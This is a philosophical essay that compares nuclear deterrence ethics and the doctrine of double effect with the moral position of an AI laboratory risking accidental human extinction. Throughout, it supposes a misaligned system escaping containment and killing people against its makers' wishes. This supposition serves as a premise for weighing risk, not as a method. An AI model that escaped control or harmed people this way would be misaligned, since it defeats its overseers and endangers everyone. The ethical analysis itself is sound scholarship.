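Anthony Kenny went further than the bishops in *The Logic of Deterrence*. In *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, a review of the book, Lackey (1986) quotes Kenny's view that a strike can be murder if it recklessly causes civilian deaths out of all proportion to its military purpose. Douglas Lackey, an American philosopher and himself a critic of deterrence, accepted this for the direct effects of battlefield nuclear weapons but not for escalation. He argued that a small nuclear strike makes a large one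 more likely, and the large one would be murder, but it does not follow that the small one is murder too. He thought the risk of escalation was real and could count heavily against an act without making it absolutely forbidden.

If Lackey is right, the argument from risk is not automatically as strong as the argument from intention. A government or laboratory that has imposed a risk can at least try to justify it, which an officer who burns a city cannot do.

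### Keeping the weapons

Even if nobody intends to fire first, a nuclear warhead may explode by accident, or a faulty warning may lead a country to launch its missiles. Some people urged the bishops to condemn deterrence altogether because, they argued, deliberate use or an accidental detonation could quickly escalate into something out of proportion to any acceptable purpose.

The bishops declined to give such a verdict, which they wrote would require "highly technical judgments about hypothetical events". They followed Pope John Paul II, who had told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence might still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament, although it was always exposed to "the real danger of explosion". The bishops accepted deterrence on strict conditions and asked for better command and control to prevent inadvertent or unauthorised use. According to *Reconsidering the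 Morality of Deterrence* (2012), they later reaffirmed this judgement and set no time limit on it.

An AI developer could cite this passage in defence. Whether a future system will escape control is also a highly technical judgement about a hypothetical event, and if such uncertainty kept the bishops from condemning missiles, it is not obvious why anyone should condemn an AI laboratory because of it. One answer is that the bishops were weighing the risk against another grave danger, the loss of whole nations' freedom and independence. Another is that they had just made a highly technical judgement themselves, about escalation. They seem to have thought that firing first was much more dangerous than keeping the weapons. If so, the level of risk explains why they judged the two differently, and someone who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous can still appeal to what they said about firing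 first.

Pope Francis (2017) reached a different verdict in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*, a speech at the Vatican that November. He spoke about the catastrophic effects of any use of nuclear weapons, then said that if we also consider the risk of "an accidental detonation as a result of error of any kind", we must firmly condemn the threat to use them and "their very possession". Davenport (2017), in *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons*, reported that Francis had not firmly condemned possession before, and that doing so extended the Church's position.

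Nuclear ethics covers few cases further from intended killing than an accidental detonation, so this sentence is important for the comparison with AI. But Francis did not say that the risk of an accident would be enough by itself to condemn the weapons. He mentioned it together with the horror of any use, and explained the condemnation by saying that the weapons serve "a mentality of fear" that affects the entire human race. He also said nothing about how likely an accident was. A nuclear warhead has no use except to destroy or to threaten destruction, while the laboratory's system might discover a cure for malaria. Elsewhere in the address, Francis said that true science is always at the service of humanity. To extend his condemnation to AI, one would have to argue that the danger of an accident can outweigh a real benefit.

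### Why imposing a risk might be wrong

The bishops and Francis were sure that some risks were wrong to take, but they did not explain in detail what makes a risk wrong, a question that philosophers tried to answer.

McMahan wanted to replace the argument from conditional intention. He imagined two countries, Sinceria and Incertia, that both face a hostile nuclear power. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate against any nuclear attack. Incertia's leaders have scruples, so they have deliberately avoided deciding what they would do. The enemy senses their hesitation and is more likely to attack them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would certainly fire back, while Incertia has a 10% chance and would fire back half the time. Incertia is then five times as likely to slaughter an enemy population. Yet the argument from conditional intention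 condemns only Sinceria, which McMahan found absurd.

McMahan concluded that deterrence is normally wrong because of the risk that someone will use the weapons. On his view, it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy under which others may do it in your name. Citizens who support a deterrent are gambling that their government will not massacre millions of people with their authority. McMahan pointed out that people can risk committing a deliberate act, as someone with a violent temper does by buying a gun.

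This principle does not quite fit the case against AI laboratories, because McMahan was worried that somebody would deliberately use the weapons. There is no comparable danger that a laboratory's managers will decide to kill everyone, and a misaligned system that killed people against its makers' wishes would not be acting in their name. Someone could widen the principle so that it also forbids risking deaths by mistake. That seems reasonable, but the wider principle would also apply to everyone who drives to work, so it cannot condemn anybody until we know how large a risk they are taking and why. McMahan also allowed that his own principle might give way if abandoning deterrence would have much worse consequences.

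In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey (1985) began from an estimate he had published three years earlier, that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed America. If disarmament brought a 15 per cent chance of such an attack, deterrence would save lives on average only by keeping the chance of a two-sided war below 1 per cent. Lackey did not believe that deterrence kept the chance that low.

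Lackey also considered who bears the risk. He cited the legal scholar George Fletcher, who held that it is unfair to impose a risk on people who cannot impose a similar one on you. Drivers meet this standard because they endanger one another. By Lackey's count, five countries with about a third of the world's population practised nuclear deterrence. The other two thirds faced a danger they could not impose in return, and the nuclear powers were trying to ensure that they never could.

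Lackey also did not think the risk from deterrence was as small as the risk from driving. He supposed that a nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause, would kill 200 million people outside the United States. American drivers, who killed about 20,000 people a year, would need 10,000 years to kill as many. He asked whether anyone could honestly believe that deterrence would last that long without a catastrophe.

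The complaint about fairness applies to AI almost unchanged. A rice farmer in Bangladesh has not agreed to let a Californian company endanger her life, and she cannot endanger its managers in return. The company might reply that she will benefit from the medicines, which would count for something if she received them. But it could not claim credit for holding back a system it knew to be deadly. When some people suggested that the United States made up for the risks of deterrence by never launching a preventive war, Lackey answered that drivers earn no special credit for staying sober.

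He also gave an example that helps in thinking about very large, unlikely disasters. A dictator offers a group of a hundred people a choice. Either he will draw one name from a hat and execute that person, or he will draw one of a hundred numbers and execute the whole group if it is 54. Each person has a one in a hundred chance of death either way, so a person who cares only about staying alive has little reason to prefer one to the other. By the same reasoning, a 1 per cent chance of human extinction is as dangerous to each person now alive as a process certain to kill 80 million people chosen at random. We would not usually let a company run such a process just because it hoped to make good medicines.

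### The existence of future people

The dictator's hat example leaves out the loss of future generations, which extinction would cause but the deaths of 80 million people would not. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) made this loss central to a second argument against deterrence. He held that ensuring future people exist is far more important than ensuring they live free of Soviet domination. If nuclear war is so much worse than domination, it is better to accept a somewhat greater chance of domination in return for a smaller chance of war. He thought the United States could make that trade by giving up its nuclear weapons and relying on other forms of defence.

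This argument does not depend on anyone's intentions. McMahan expected nuclear war partly because it might well begin by accident or mistake, most likely when one side wrongly believed it was under attack. He noted that false alarms were disturbingly frequent. To apply the argument to AI, we can replace Soviet domination with whatever we would lose by developing AI more slowly, such as some years of medical progress. Such a delay is surely less bad than Soviet rule, so the argument for caution looks even stronger than it did in 1986. But it works only if going more slowly would make extinction less likely, and developers who expect a less careful rival to overtake them deny that it would.

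Hans Jonas, a German-born Jewish philosopher who taught in New York, wanted a rule that did not depend on such comparisons. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he started from the fact that nearly everything we do unavoidably puts other people's interests at stake to some extent. He argued that a statesman may sometimes risk his country's whole future if that is the only way to save it from something terrible, but not just to make a tolerable life better. Jonas thought the great projects of modern technology were mostly gambles of the forbidden kind, since people undertake them for progress and not to escape disaster.

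Jonas held that a person may perhaps choose to risk his own life, but no one may stake the existence of humanity. People living today cannot consent on behalf of everyone who would come after them, and he believed we have a duty to ensure that there are people in the future. He also thought that when the stakes are this high, we should give more weight to a serious forecast of disaster than to an equally serious forecast of success.

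Jonas's rule fits the laboratory better than anything in the bishops' letter. It applies to unintended harm and to peaceful technology, and it sets no minimum probability. But it gives no guidance when every option puts humanity at stake. For a laboratory that sincerely believes a worse system will kill everyone unless it builds a better one first, holding back is also a gamble. The rule also needs some way to exclude far-fetched dangers, or an invented catastrophe would be enough to prohibit a harmless technology. Jonas required only that fears be well founded, but people disagree about whether the fear of AI is.

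### The reply that some risk is unavoidable

Defenders of deterrence thought critics considered only one of the risks. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics of the Bomb* gives the usual reply, that the choice is between a small risk of a very great harm and a larger risk of a lesser one. Even Lackey complained that Kenny dwelt on how terrible a nuclear war would be and neglected how likely it was. Horror at nuclear war does not answer the argument of someone who believes that a Soviet attack is nearly certain without deterrence and very unlikely with it.

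Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had been in charge of policy against the spread of nuclear weapons under President Carter, gave the reply in more detail. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) returned to his 1986 book and described a paradox of deterrence. Nuclear weapons deter nobody unless they might go off, and the more likely they are to go off, the greater the danger, so deterrence can never be perfectly safe. But disarming alone might embolden an aggressor, and the country that tried it could end up "both red and dead". Nye concluded that some risk is unavoidable and that the moral task is to reduce it.

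Critics often reply that even a small yearly risk adds up. With a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, the chance of at least one war in a century is about 63 per cent. Nye objects that this treats each year like a separate coin toss, when people can learn from a narrow escape. He thinks war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened everyone the year before. He also quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's calculation that if the risk is 1 per cent this year and we cut it by a fifth each year, the yearly risks will never add up to more than 5 per cent. Nye believes that we can live moral lives with that probability.

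He argues well against forbidding all risk, but he has not shown that any particular risk is acceptable. Garwin's total stays small only because the risk keeps falling. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent, a war would eventually become almost certain. Rendall (2007) similarly objected that even if deterrence makes war less likely now, it leaves an eventual catastrophe to our descendants. Nye answers that we owe future generations a high chance of survival, not freedom from all risk.

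Nye is less convincing about Ramsey's example of babies tied to car bumpers. He says it misdescribes just deterrence because people today do not suffer from nuclear anxiety the way the babies would suffer on the bumpers. But Ramsey would have thought it wrong to tie babies to cars even if they slept through every journey. Endangering people can wrong them even if they never find out, and many of the people AI might endanger have hardly heard of the danger.

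Applied to AI, Nye's standard would let a laboratory take some risk, but only while it is making that risk smaller. A company could try to meet the standard by testing each system more carefully than the last. But the systems may become more powerful faster than the tests improve, and then the yearly risk would rise and Garwin's sum would no longer reassure us. Nye also held that when a hoped-for result depends on a long chain of uncertain events, we need a reasonable prospect of success before we act, and that failing to check for one is culpable negligence. Managers who cut their testing short would have trouble defending themselves against that charge.

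The two defences also differ. Nye thinks that nuclear weapons help to prevent the war that everyone fears. A company that develops AI for medicine and profit cannot make a similar claim, because it is creating a new danger in return for a different kind of good. Only a company that builds a dangerous system to prevent a worse one resembles the deterring government, and it would have to show that its project makes the worse one less likely.

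### What the Vatican has said about AI

The Vatican has begun to use some of its language about nuclear weapons for AI. In January 2025 two of its departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence, with Francis's approval. Its section on warfare starts with autonomous weapons and argues that only a small step separates machines that kill precisely on their own from machines capable of destruction on a large scale, and that some AI researchers therefore see an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity itself. The note says this danger deserves serious attention and repeats the call in *Gaudium et Spes* to evaluate war with "an entirely new attitude". In 1983 the American bishops had introduced their discussion of nuclear weapons with the same line, in a translation that called for "a completely fresh reappraisal of war".

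A Vatican text applies the Council's teaching on modern war to the possibility that AI will destroy humanity, but it leaves out most of what worries AI researchers. The laboratory in the opening case is trying to do science and has built no weapon, so a new attitude to war would not obviously change anything it does.

In its next paragraph, *Antiqua et Nova* contrasts the "theoretical risks" of AI with the "more immediate and pressing concern" that malicious people will misuse it, and points to past atrocities as a warning. This puts the emphasis back on people who intend harm. It then demands a clear stand against all uses of technology that "inherently threaten human life and dignity", especially military ones. A research system that will probably be safe but might kill everyone does not clearly fit that description. Elsewhere, *Antiqua et Nova* treats artificial general intelligence, meaning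 AI that could match people at any intellectual task, as hypothetical.

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, compared AI with nuclear weapons more directly in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), delivered on 25 May at the launch of his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. He said that AI "needs to be disarmed", and that he had chosen such a strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences. He recalled that the Church had long worked for nuclear disarmament and said that AI must now be disarmed in a similar sense, by freeing it from ways of thinking that make it a tool of "domination, exclusion and death".

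He did not mean that people should get rid of AI, as the Church wants them to do with nuclear weapons. In the same passage he compared AI to nuclear energy, which should serve everyone. Paragraph 110 of the encyclical itself, *Magnifica Humanitas*, explains that disarming AI means freeing it from "armed" competition, which Leo sees in business as well as in military affairs. He describes a race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets, driven by a desire for geopolitical or commercial dominance. Disarming AI also means breaking up monopolies, opening the technology to public debate and preventing it from dominating humanity.

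Leo comes closer to the unintended catastrophe than *Antiqua et Nova* does, because he criticises the race itself. Two companies that each cut their safety testing for fear of the other are competing in just the way he wants to end, even if both are making medicines. The encyclical also discusses how the race corrupts its participants and what duties researchers have, but those are questions about who is to blame. Even so, the harms he connects with the race in paragraph 110 are domination, monopoly and exclusion. He does not say there that it might kill everyone, and he does not discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in the encyclical's passages on what AI is and how to govern it.

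Those passages do contain most of what an argument about risk would need. In *Magnifica Humanitas* Leo observes that developers "cultivate" today's systems more than build them, and that even they have only a limited understanding of how the systems work. He calls for rigorous evaluation and at times "a slower pace in adopting AI", and he wants politics to be able to slow things down when everything is accelerating. In the address he warned that we "cannot be careless with our most powerful technical instruments", and a person can be careless without wishing anyone harm.

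Writing about the first nuclear shot, the American bishops held that no one may expose the human community to a possible catastrophe without any experience of controlling it, and that those who believe they can control it must prove it. Leo says that the makers of AI do not fully understand what they are making. Together, these claims seem to imply that if their next system might be able to escape control and kill everyone, they must not release it until they can show that it is safe. I think a Catholic theologian could defend this argument without stretching the meaning of either text, but neither the bishops nor Leo made it.

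The weak point is the word "might", which covers both likely and unlikely disasters. The bishops condemned the first shot because they thought escalation very likely, but they tolerated missiles in silos even though an accident was possible. A developer who puts the chance of disaster from a new AI system at one in a thousand can compare it to the missile in its silo, while a critic who puts the chance at one in five will compare it to the first shot.

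## What double effect says about a catastrophe nobody wants

The American bishops gave no general rule for deciding when a risk of unintended death is acceptable. The principle of double effect, which people on both sides of the nuclear debate relied on, offers a more detailed test. An AI laboratory whose managers wish nobody harm can easily meet most of the usual conditions, but it has much more trouble meeting a requirement that the standard list leaves out.

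### From self-defence to four conditions

The principle grew out of a narrower question, which Thomas Aquinas took up in the thirteenth century in an article of his *Summa Theologiae* headed *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* He answered that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. Someone who fights off an attacker may both save his own life and kill the attacker, and the act is lawful if he intends only to save himself and uses no more violence than necessary. Aquinas let soldiers and officers of justice, but not private citizens, intend to kill for the public good.

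Later theologians turned this into a general principle. Rovie (2006), in *Reevaluating Double Effect*, traces it from Aquinas through the Salmanticenses, a group of Carmelite theologians at Salamanca, to the French Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury, who applied it to the whole of moral theology in the middle of the nineteenth century. Rovie argues that the modern version is quite different from what Aquinas wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a standard formulation that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. A person may do something that they expect to have both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

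1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Suppose a pilot in a just war bombs an arms factory next to a housing estate. Attacking an arms factory is a legitimate act of war. The pilot wants to destroy the factory and doesn't want to kill the neighbours. The bombs would stop the factory working even if the estate were empty. The remaining question is whether the factory matters enough to justify the neighbours' deaths.

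Mangan's list omits Aquinas's rule about necessary violence. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* includes it in the condition on intention, which says that a person who could attain the good effect without the bad one should do so. Under this rule, if the pilot could stop the factory just as well by bombing an isolated power station, he has no excuse for hitting the estate, however important the factory is.

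### Accepting costs to protect others

Michael Walzer thought the four conditions were too easy for soldiers to meet. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he retold a story from the memoirs of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to clear cellars in a French village. The safest method was to throw a bomb in before looking. Richards and another man shouted down one cellar twice, but the family inside was too frightened to answer. The men were about to pull the pins when a young woman from the family came up the steps.

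Walzer argued that the usual conditions of double effect would have allowed Richards to throw the bomb without shouting. Clearing cellars was a legitimate act of war, killing civilians would not have helped him, and over many cellars the harm might well have been proportionate to the military gain. Yet Richards was right to shout, even though the warning gave any Germans in the cellar a chance to come out firing.

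Walzer therefore also required that a person aiming at a good effect try to reduce the foreseen harm, and accept risks or losses himself in doing so. Soldiers need not, however, take risks so great that the operation would almost certainly fail. Walzer said that civilians have a right to due care, and he compared their case to that of a gas company working under a street. The company must follow very strict safety standards, but it may relax them if the work is urgently needed to prevent an explosion in the next street.

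A laboratory can accept losses in this way by giving up revenue or its lead over competitors. But delay can also harm other people, since patients may die waiting for a treatment that the system would have found. Walzer's demand requires the managers to accept their own losses but doesn't settle what they should do about the patients, whose need for treatment is the basis of the strongest defence of going ahead.

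### Quinlan's scale and Wicker's bees

In *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, a reply to the American bishops, the British defence official Michael Quinlan (1987) made one of the most careful attempts to show that double effect could permit nuclear retaliation. He ruled out strikes meant to destroy a population, but thought a strike on other targets might stop an aggressor by disrupting its economy or weakening its government's control. Such a strike would probably kill very large numbers of noncombatants, and he called these deaths "unpurposed".

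Quinlan argued that such deaths could be permissible by imagining a case where stopping a tyrant's aggression would cause a hundred of them. He thought almost everyone would find that "morally tolerable", but would find a hundred million deaths disproportionate in any circumstances. So there must be a number in between at which the deaths become disproportionate, and a state could plan its forces to keep deaths at or just below that point in the worst case. Quinlan thought the point might lie in the many millions, given what Hitler and Stalin had done and the losses it had taken to defeat Hitler.

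This case is very different from that of a man fighting off an attacker. Once Quinlan had classed the deaths as unpurposed, almost the only question left was how many were too many. Extinction would mean eight billion deaths, eighty times the number he thought nothing could justify. A laboratory that knew its system would kill everyone could not justify it by any benefit, so a laboratory's defence has to be that the deaths are unlikely. Quinlan's numbers do not help in judging that defence, because he was counting deaths that a strike would actually cause.

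Wicker (2009), in *Double Effect*, objected to classing the deaths as side effects. He used an example that Quinlan himself had suggested. A man driving down the motorway kills some flies on his windscreen, and their deaths are a side effect of his driving. Now suppose that a friend, an entomologist, has asked him for some flies, and he collects them by driving down the same motorway. His movements are the same, but killing flies is now part of what he is doing.

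Wicker then supposed that the law forbids killing bees, and that nobody can collect flies this way without killing some bees. He denied that the driver can excuse himself by saying that he only wanted the flies, because killing the bees is "part and parcel" of doing what Fred asked. In the same way, a submarine commander who is ordered to explode a nuclear weapon at a naval headquarters near Murmansk cannot obey without killing the families who live there. Their deaths look like a side effect only if we leave them out of our description of the order. Wicker thought that a court should decide which description fits, since the nuclear power would otherwise be judging its own case.

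Wicker was right that people cannot pick whichever description of an act suits them. Porter (2015), in *Choice, Causality, and Relation*, argues that Aquinas did not allow this either, and that good overall aims do not entitle a person to redescribe a particular act. But Wicker's argument seems too broad. He treats the bees' deaths as a direct effect largely because Fred and the driver know they will happen. By that standard, every foreseen death is a direct effect, and Anscombe's air force, which attacks dockyards as carefully as it can, would be as guilty as the officer who burns a city. Foreseeing a death can make a person answerable for it without making it part of their plan.

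Wicker allowed one exception, which is more useful for thinking about AI. Suppose the driver could fit a net over the windscreen that let flies through but kept out nearly all the bees. The few bees that got through would then be genuine side effects, and the driver would only have to ask whether there were too many. Wicker knew of no equivalent for Murmansk. He did not think very accurate targeting was enough, because planning to avoid killing the families is different from making sure that most of them survive.

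A laboratory's tests and containment measures are like a net meant to keep bees from being killed. But a slightly leaky net kills only a few bees, while a single failure to contain a sufficiently dangerous system could kill everyone, leaving the laboratory no chance to fix its safeguards after the first deaths. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, compares people to the insects instead, warning that our extinction might be as incidental as the daily slaughter of insects on freeways. In that case, even the AI would not be aiming at anyone's death.

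### Harms that are too close to the plan

Wicker's dispute with Quinlan is an example of what philosophers call the problem of closeness. In a case made famous by Philippa Foot, cavers are trapped because a fat man is stuck in the mouth of the cave. The water is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. They could claim that they intend only to clear the opening, and that the man's death is a side effect of blowing him to pieces. Hardly anyone would accept this, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with it, since the cavers would be glad if he somehow survived.

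If we excuse the cavers, the officer who burns a city can say he only needs the enemy government to believe its people are dead. But counting every certain result as intended would also condemn the pilot who bombs the arms factory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged.

The laboratory's managers mostly avoid this problem, because nothing they plan to do is as close to killing everyone as blowing a man up is to killing him. The deaths would happen only if the plan failed. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke has described cases in which the good and bad effects are "incompatible outcomes", such as that of a parent who throws a child out of a burning building to save its life. The child will either survive the fall or die from it. The AI case is similar. The laboratory easily satisfies the condition on means, because everyone's death would leave nobody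 to cure and so could not be the way to produce cures.

One exception could arise in Critch and Tsimerman's slow scenario, where landowners replace crops with infrastructure for machines until people starve. A company that took the last fields, knowing that people had no other food, would be in much the same position as the cavers. It could say that it only wanted the land, but taking the land would be very hard to separate from starving the people.

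A laboratory might also release a system partly to find out how it fails. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed that we should worry most about harm that comes to people because someone deliberately involves them in something to further a purpose, even if the harm itself doesn't serve that purpose. A laboratory that treats the public as test subjects involves them in this way. Quinn did not think such acts were always wrong, but he thought they needed a greater benefit to justify them.

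### The case for going ahead

A developer can build a strong defence on the four conditions. Training an AI system to do science is a legitimate act. The managers intend to find cures, and the deaths would not help them do so. The remaining condition is a proportionate reason for the risk, and the hoped-for benefits are enormous. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind say they believe the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI) outweigh the risks if developers take appropriate precautions. They expect AGI to raise living standards across the world and deepen human knowledge. They also point out that never building it would avoid all its harms but mean giving up these benefits.

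One could question whether building AGI is legitimate at all. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence may not be good for a species in the long run, so we should ask whether AGI is desirable, not only how to make it safe. It argues that people who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable, but it does not call for a ban. Doubts about whether an invention will turn out well also do not make building it wrong in itself, in the way that torture is, so it seems better to consider them when judging proportion.

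The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about extinction, has supplied the figures that a developer would need. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) does not rely on double effect. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone will eventually die if nothing changes.

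In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If a superintelligence cured ageing and gave them the constant death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more. Let *x* be the chance that launching the system kills everyone at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so *x* must be below about 97 per cent. If the system added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

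Bostrom deliberately considered only people who are already alive. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said a final judgement would have to include other important factors. One obvious factor is the lives of future generations, which McMahan thought mattered far more than the benefits of deterrence.

The comparison with surgery also does not fit double effect well. A surgeon operates on a dying patient because the operation is less likely to kill the patient than the disease is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the surgeon therefore intends to impose this lower risk as a means of saving the patient's life. If so, the risk is not a side effect, and something other than double effect must explain why the operation is permissible.

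The natural explanation is that the patient agreed to it. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority. Without it, they are more like a surgeon who operates on people in the street because the odds are good than one whose patient is willing.

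### Riedener's reply

Riedener considers a Christian who argues that we need not worry about extinction so long as nobody intends it. He calls this argument "a non-starter". For example, a driver may not endanger people by speeding over a crossing just to be on time for a faculty meeting. Aquinas held that someone who kills by accident through lack of due care is in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide, so there is "no blanket permission for the well-intentioned". On Riedener's reading of Aquinas, we must also ask how good the intended effect is, how bad the foreseen effect is, and whether the harmful act is necessary to achieve the good.

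Riedener gives three reasons for thinking extinction exceptionally bad, none of which depends on how many people die. The first is that humanity has a natural duty to continue itself. Individuals may stay childless, but if humanity died out, it would have failed in that duty completely and permanently. The second is pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin. People who lost control of their own inventions would have overestimated their mastery of them and accidentally made a decision over life and death that belongs to God. The third is that extinction would destroy the only bodily creatures God made in his own image.

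As for necessity, Riedener grants that many dangerous technologies promise important goods, but he thinks there are less risky ways to get nearly all of them. He suggests research on the dangers, and global political measures for peace and AI safety. Since these would lower the risk without really jeopardising the benefits, he concludes that we are absolutely obliged to do both.

Riedener also rejects the excuse that helping the poor today should come before preventing a remote catastrophe because Christian charity allows people to care more about those close to them. He argues that avoiding extinction is not charity but a negative duty, a duty not to do something wrong. It is also a perfect duty, so we may not choose when to fulfil it. If an act will kill someone, it makes no moral difference whether the death comes next month or in a thousand years. Nor can anyone make up for breaking such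 a duty by doing good elsewhere, so a laboratory that gave half its profits to famine relief would still have no right to release a system carelessly.

Double effect requires us to weigh the good and bad effects of the same act, so a cure for malaria that the system discovers counts in its favour, but a separate donation of mosquito nets does not. The people who want to prevent extinction must obey strict rules too, and Riedener says that they generally may not kill, lie or steal for that purpose, even if killing an innocent scientist would reduce the risk.

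He admits in a footnote that Aquinas did not deal with uncertainty when discussing double effect. Aquinas seems to have used "foreseen" to mean known with certainty, and nobody is certain that AI will cause extinction. Elsewhere, Aquinas wrote that unforeseen consequences make an act worse if they follow from its nature and in most cases, but not if they follow "by accident and seldom". A one in twenty chance of killing everyone would then not count at all against releasing a system.

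Riedener thinks this must be a mistake. Throwing stones off a cliff might kill passers-by in only 5 per cent of cases, but it would still be wrong. He says Aquinas lacked the concept of expected value, which weights each possible result by its probability, and that we should now interpret double effect using that concept or something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Cataldo reports that the Catholic tradition also takes the certainty of the bad effect into account when judging proportion.

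The stone-throwing example is convincing partly because the thrower has so little to gain. The same 5 per cent risk might be acceptable if a worker had to clear loose rocks from the cliff before they fell on a village, and had no way to warn the walkers below. So the example shows that a low probability of harm is no excuse by itself, but not how much risk a good purpose can justify. Expected value also helps Bostrom's case, since it counts a small chance of an enormous benefit as well as a small chance of an enormous harm. Riedener's case against the laboratory therefore depends heavily on whether there is a safer way to get the benefits.

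Some of the argument may not apply to an AI company. Riedener asks what humanity as a whole ought to do, so applying his answer to a single company extends his argument. He also concentrates on cases in which we die out before another form of intelligence has replaced us. A misaligned system that killed everyone and carried on without us might not be such a case. His points about pride and the duty to continue the species would still apply, but he leaves open whether the universe would lose value if a more perfect form of reason took our place.

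### Training now or in two years

Suppose a laboratory can train a powerful research system now, or first spend two years testing smaller systems and improving its containment. To use invented numbers, the chance that the system will escape and kill everyone is 10 per cent if the laboratory trains it now and 4 per cent if it waits. Suppose also that if the system works, it will immediately end all deaths from disease, ageing and other causes, which is about as much as any developer could hope for.

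Training a research system is just as legitimate this year as it will be in two years. Under either plan, the managers intend to find cures, and the deaths would not help them. So the conditions on the act, the intention and the means give us no reason to prefer one plan to the other.

The proportionality condition does not settle the matter either. If the only alternative were never to train the system, Bostrom's simple model would strongly favour training it now, because a 10 per cent risk is far below the model's 97 per cent threshold. Someone who gives great weight to future generations may disagree, but a developer who accepts the model can sincerely say there is a proportionate reason for the risk.

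The requirement of necessity separates the plans because it makes the managers compare training now with training later. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people would die during a two-year delay, or nearly 1.6 per cent of the eight billion alive. If the laboratory trains now, each person has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy the cures. If it waits, that chance is about 94.5 per cent, because each person has about a 98.4 per cent chance of surviving the delay and then a 96 per cent chance of surviving the launch.

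Waiting is therefore better even for people already alive, after counting every patient who dies in the meantime. The laboratory can obtain the cures without imposing the extra 6 percentage points of risk. Waiting would remain better as long as two years of testing brought the risk below about 8.6 per cent.

In Bostrom's simple model, a cure for ageing is worth almost any risk. A laboratory that considered only proportion could therefore leave nearly any danger in place, however easy it was to remove. Its managers might reply that their goal is cures this year, which only training now can achieve. That reply is like choosing a convenient description of the act. The lives that would be lost in two years matter, and the calculation already includes them. But the managers cannot make a risk necessary by building the schedule into their goal. Walzer made a similar complaint about armies, which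 often call a measure necessary when it only improves their odds.

A better reply is that waiting might not make the system much safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race but sets out the argument that progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims we want, may depend on studying more capable systems. If two years of work on smaller systems would reduce the risk only from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, the laboratory in the example should train now.

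Bostrom draws a different lesson from the same idea. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the powerful system exists, when researchers can study it under controlled conditions. In many versions of his model, it is best to build the system quickly and then pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years. So the laboratory has a third option of training now but testing the finished system before releasing it.

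If the system can do no harm before its release, this may well be the best of the three plans, and releasing it untested would be very hard to defend. If it might escape during the tests, training it early is dangerous, and the managers would have to weigh that danger against what they expected to learn. Bostrom notes that testing is valuable only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision. A laboratory that would release the system regardless of the results is like a soldier who shouts into a cellar and throws the bomb without waiting for an answer.

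### If a rival will not wait

Suppose a less careful rival plans to release its own system next year, with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Waiting would no longer reduce the risk to 4 per cent, because the rival's system would arrive first. If the laboratory can stop the rival by training and releasing its own system now, everyone faces a 10 per cent risk instead of 20 per cent. The early release might then be necessary, as long as nothing safer would also stop the rival.

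But the rival may carry on. The world would then face both dangers, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one system kills everyone is 28 per cent. Suppose a laboratory that waits will not need to release its own system if the rival's works. Releasing first then reduces the overall danger only if it has at least a 44 per cent chance of stopping the rival.

So managers who say that a rival will release its system anyway have not shown that their own release is necessary. If the rival will go ahead whatever they do, their own release adds a second danger to the first. They need to explain how releasing their system would prevent the rival's release or make it safer. Whether the rival's behaviour reduces their share of the blame is a separate question.

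They must also consider other ways of stopping the rival. They could offer to share their safety methods, propose that both companies wait, or ask a government to make them wait. If they have tried none of these, they can hardly claim that they had to release the system early. Walzer's gas company may relax its standards when a leak in the next street is about to explode. Its excuse is much weaker if its own hurried work caused the leak, and a laboratory's excuse is similarly weakened if its rival is rushing mainly because the laboratory is rushing.

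## The view that recklessness is the right charge

On one view, the managers of an AI laboratory do something seriously wrong if they endanger other people without a proportionate reason, even if they intend no harm. The same is true of a motorist who speeds past a school as the children come out. Someone who accuses the managers of recklessness can therefore set aside disputes about what they intended and ask only what danger they created, what they knew about it and what they had to gain.

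### Killing by chance

Thomas Aquinas followed *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* with an article on whether a person who kills someone by chance is guilty of murder. He argued that a chance death is not in itself a sin, because every sin is voluntary and chance events are by definition unintended. But he thought a death can be indirectly voluntary if someone should have removed its cause and did not.

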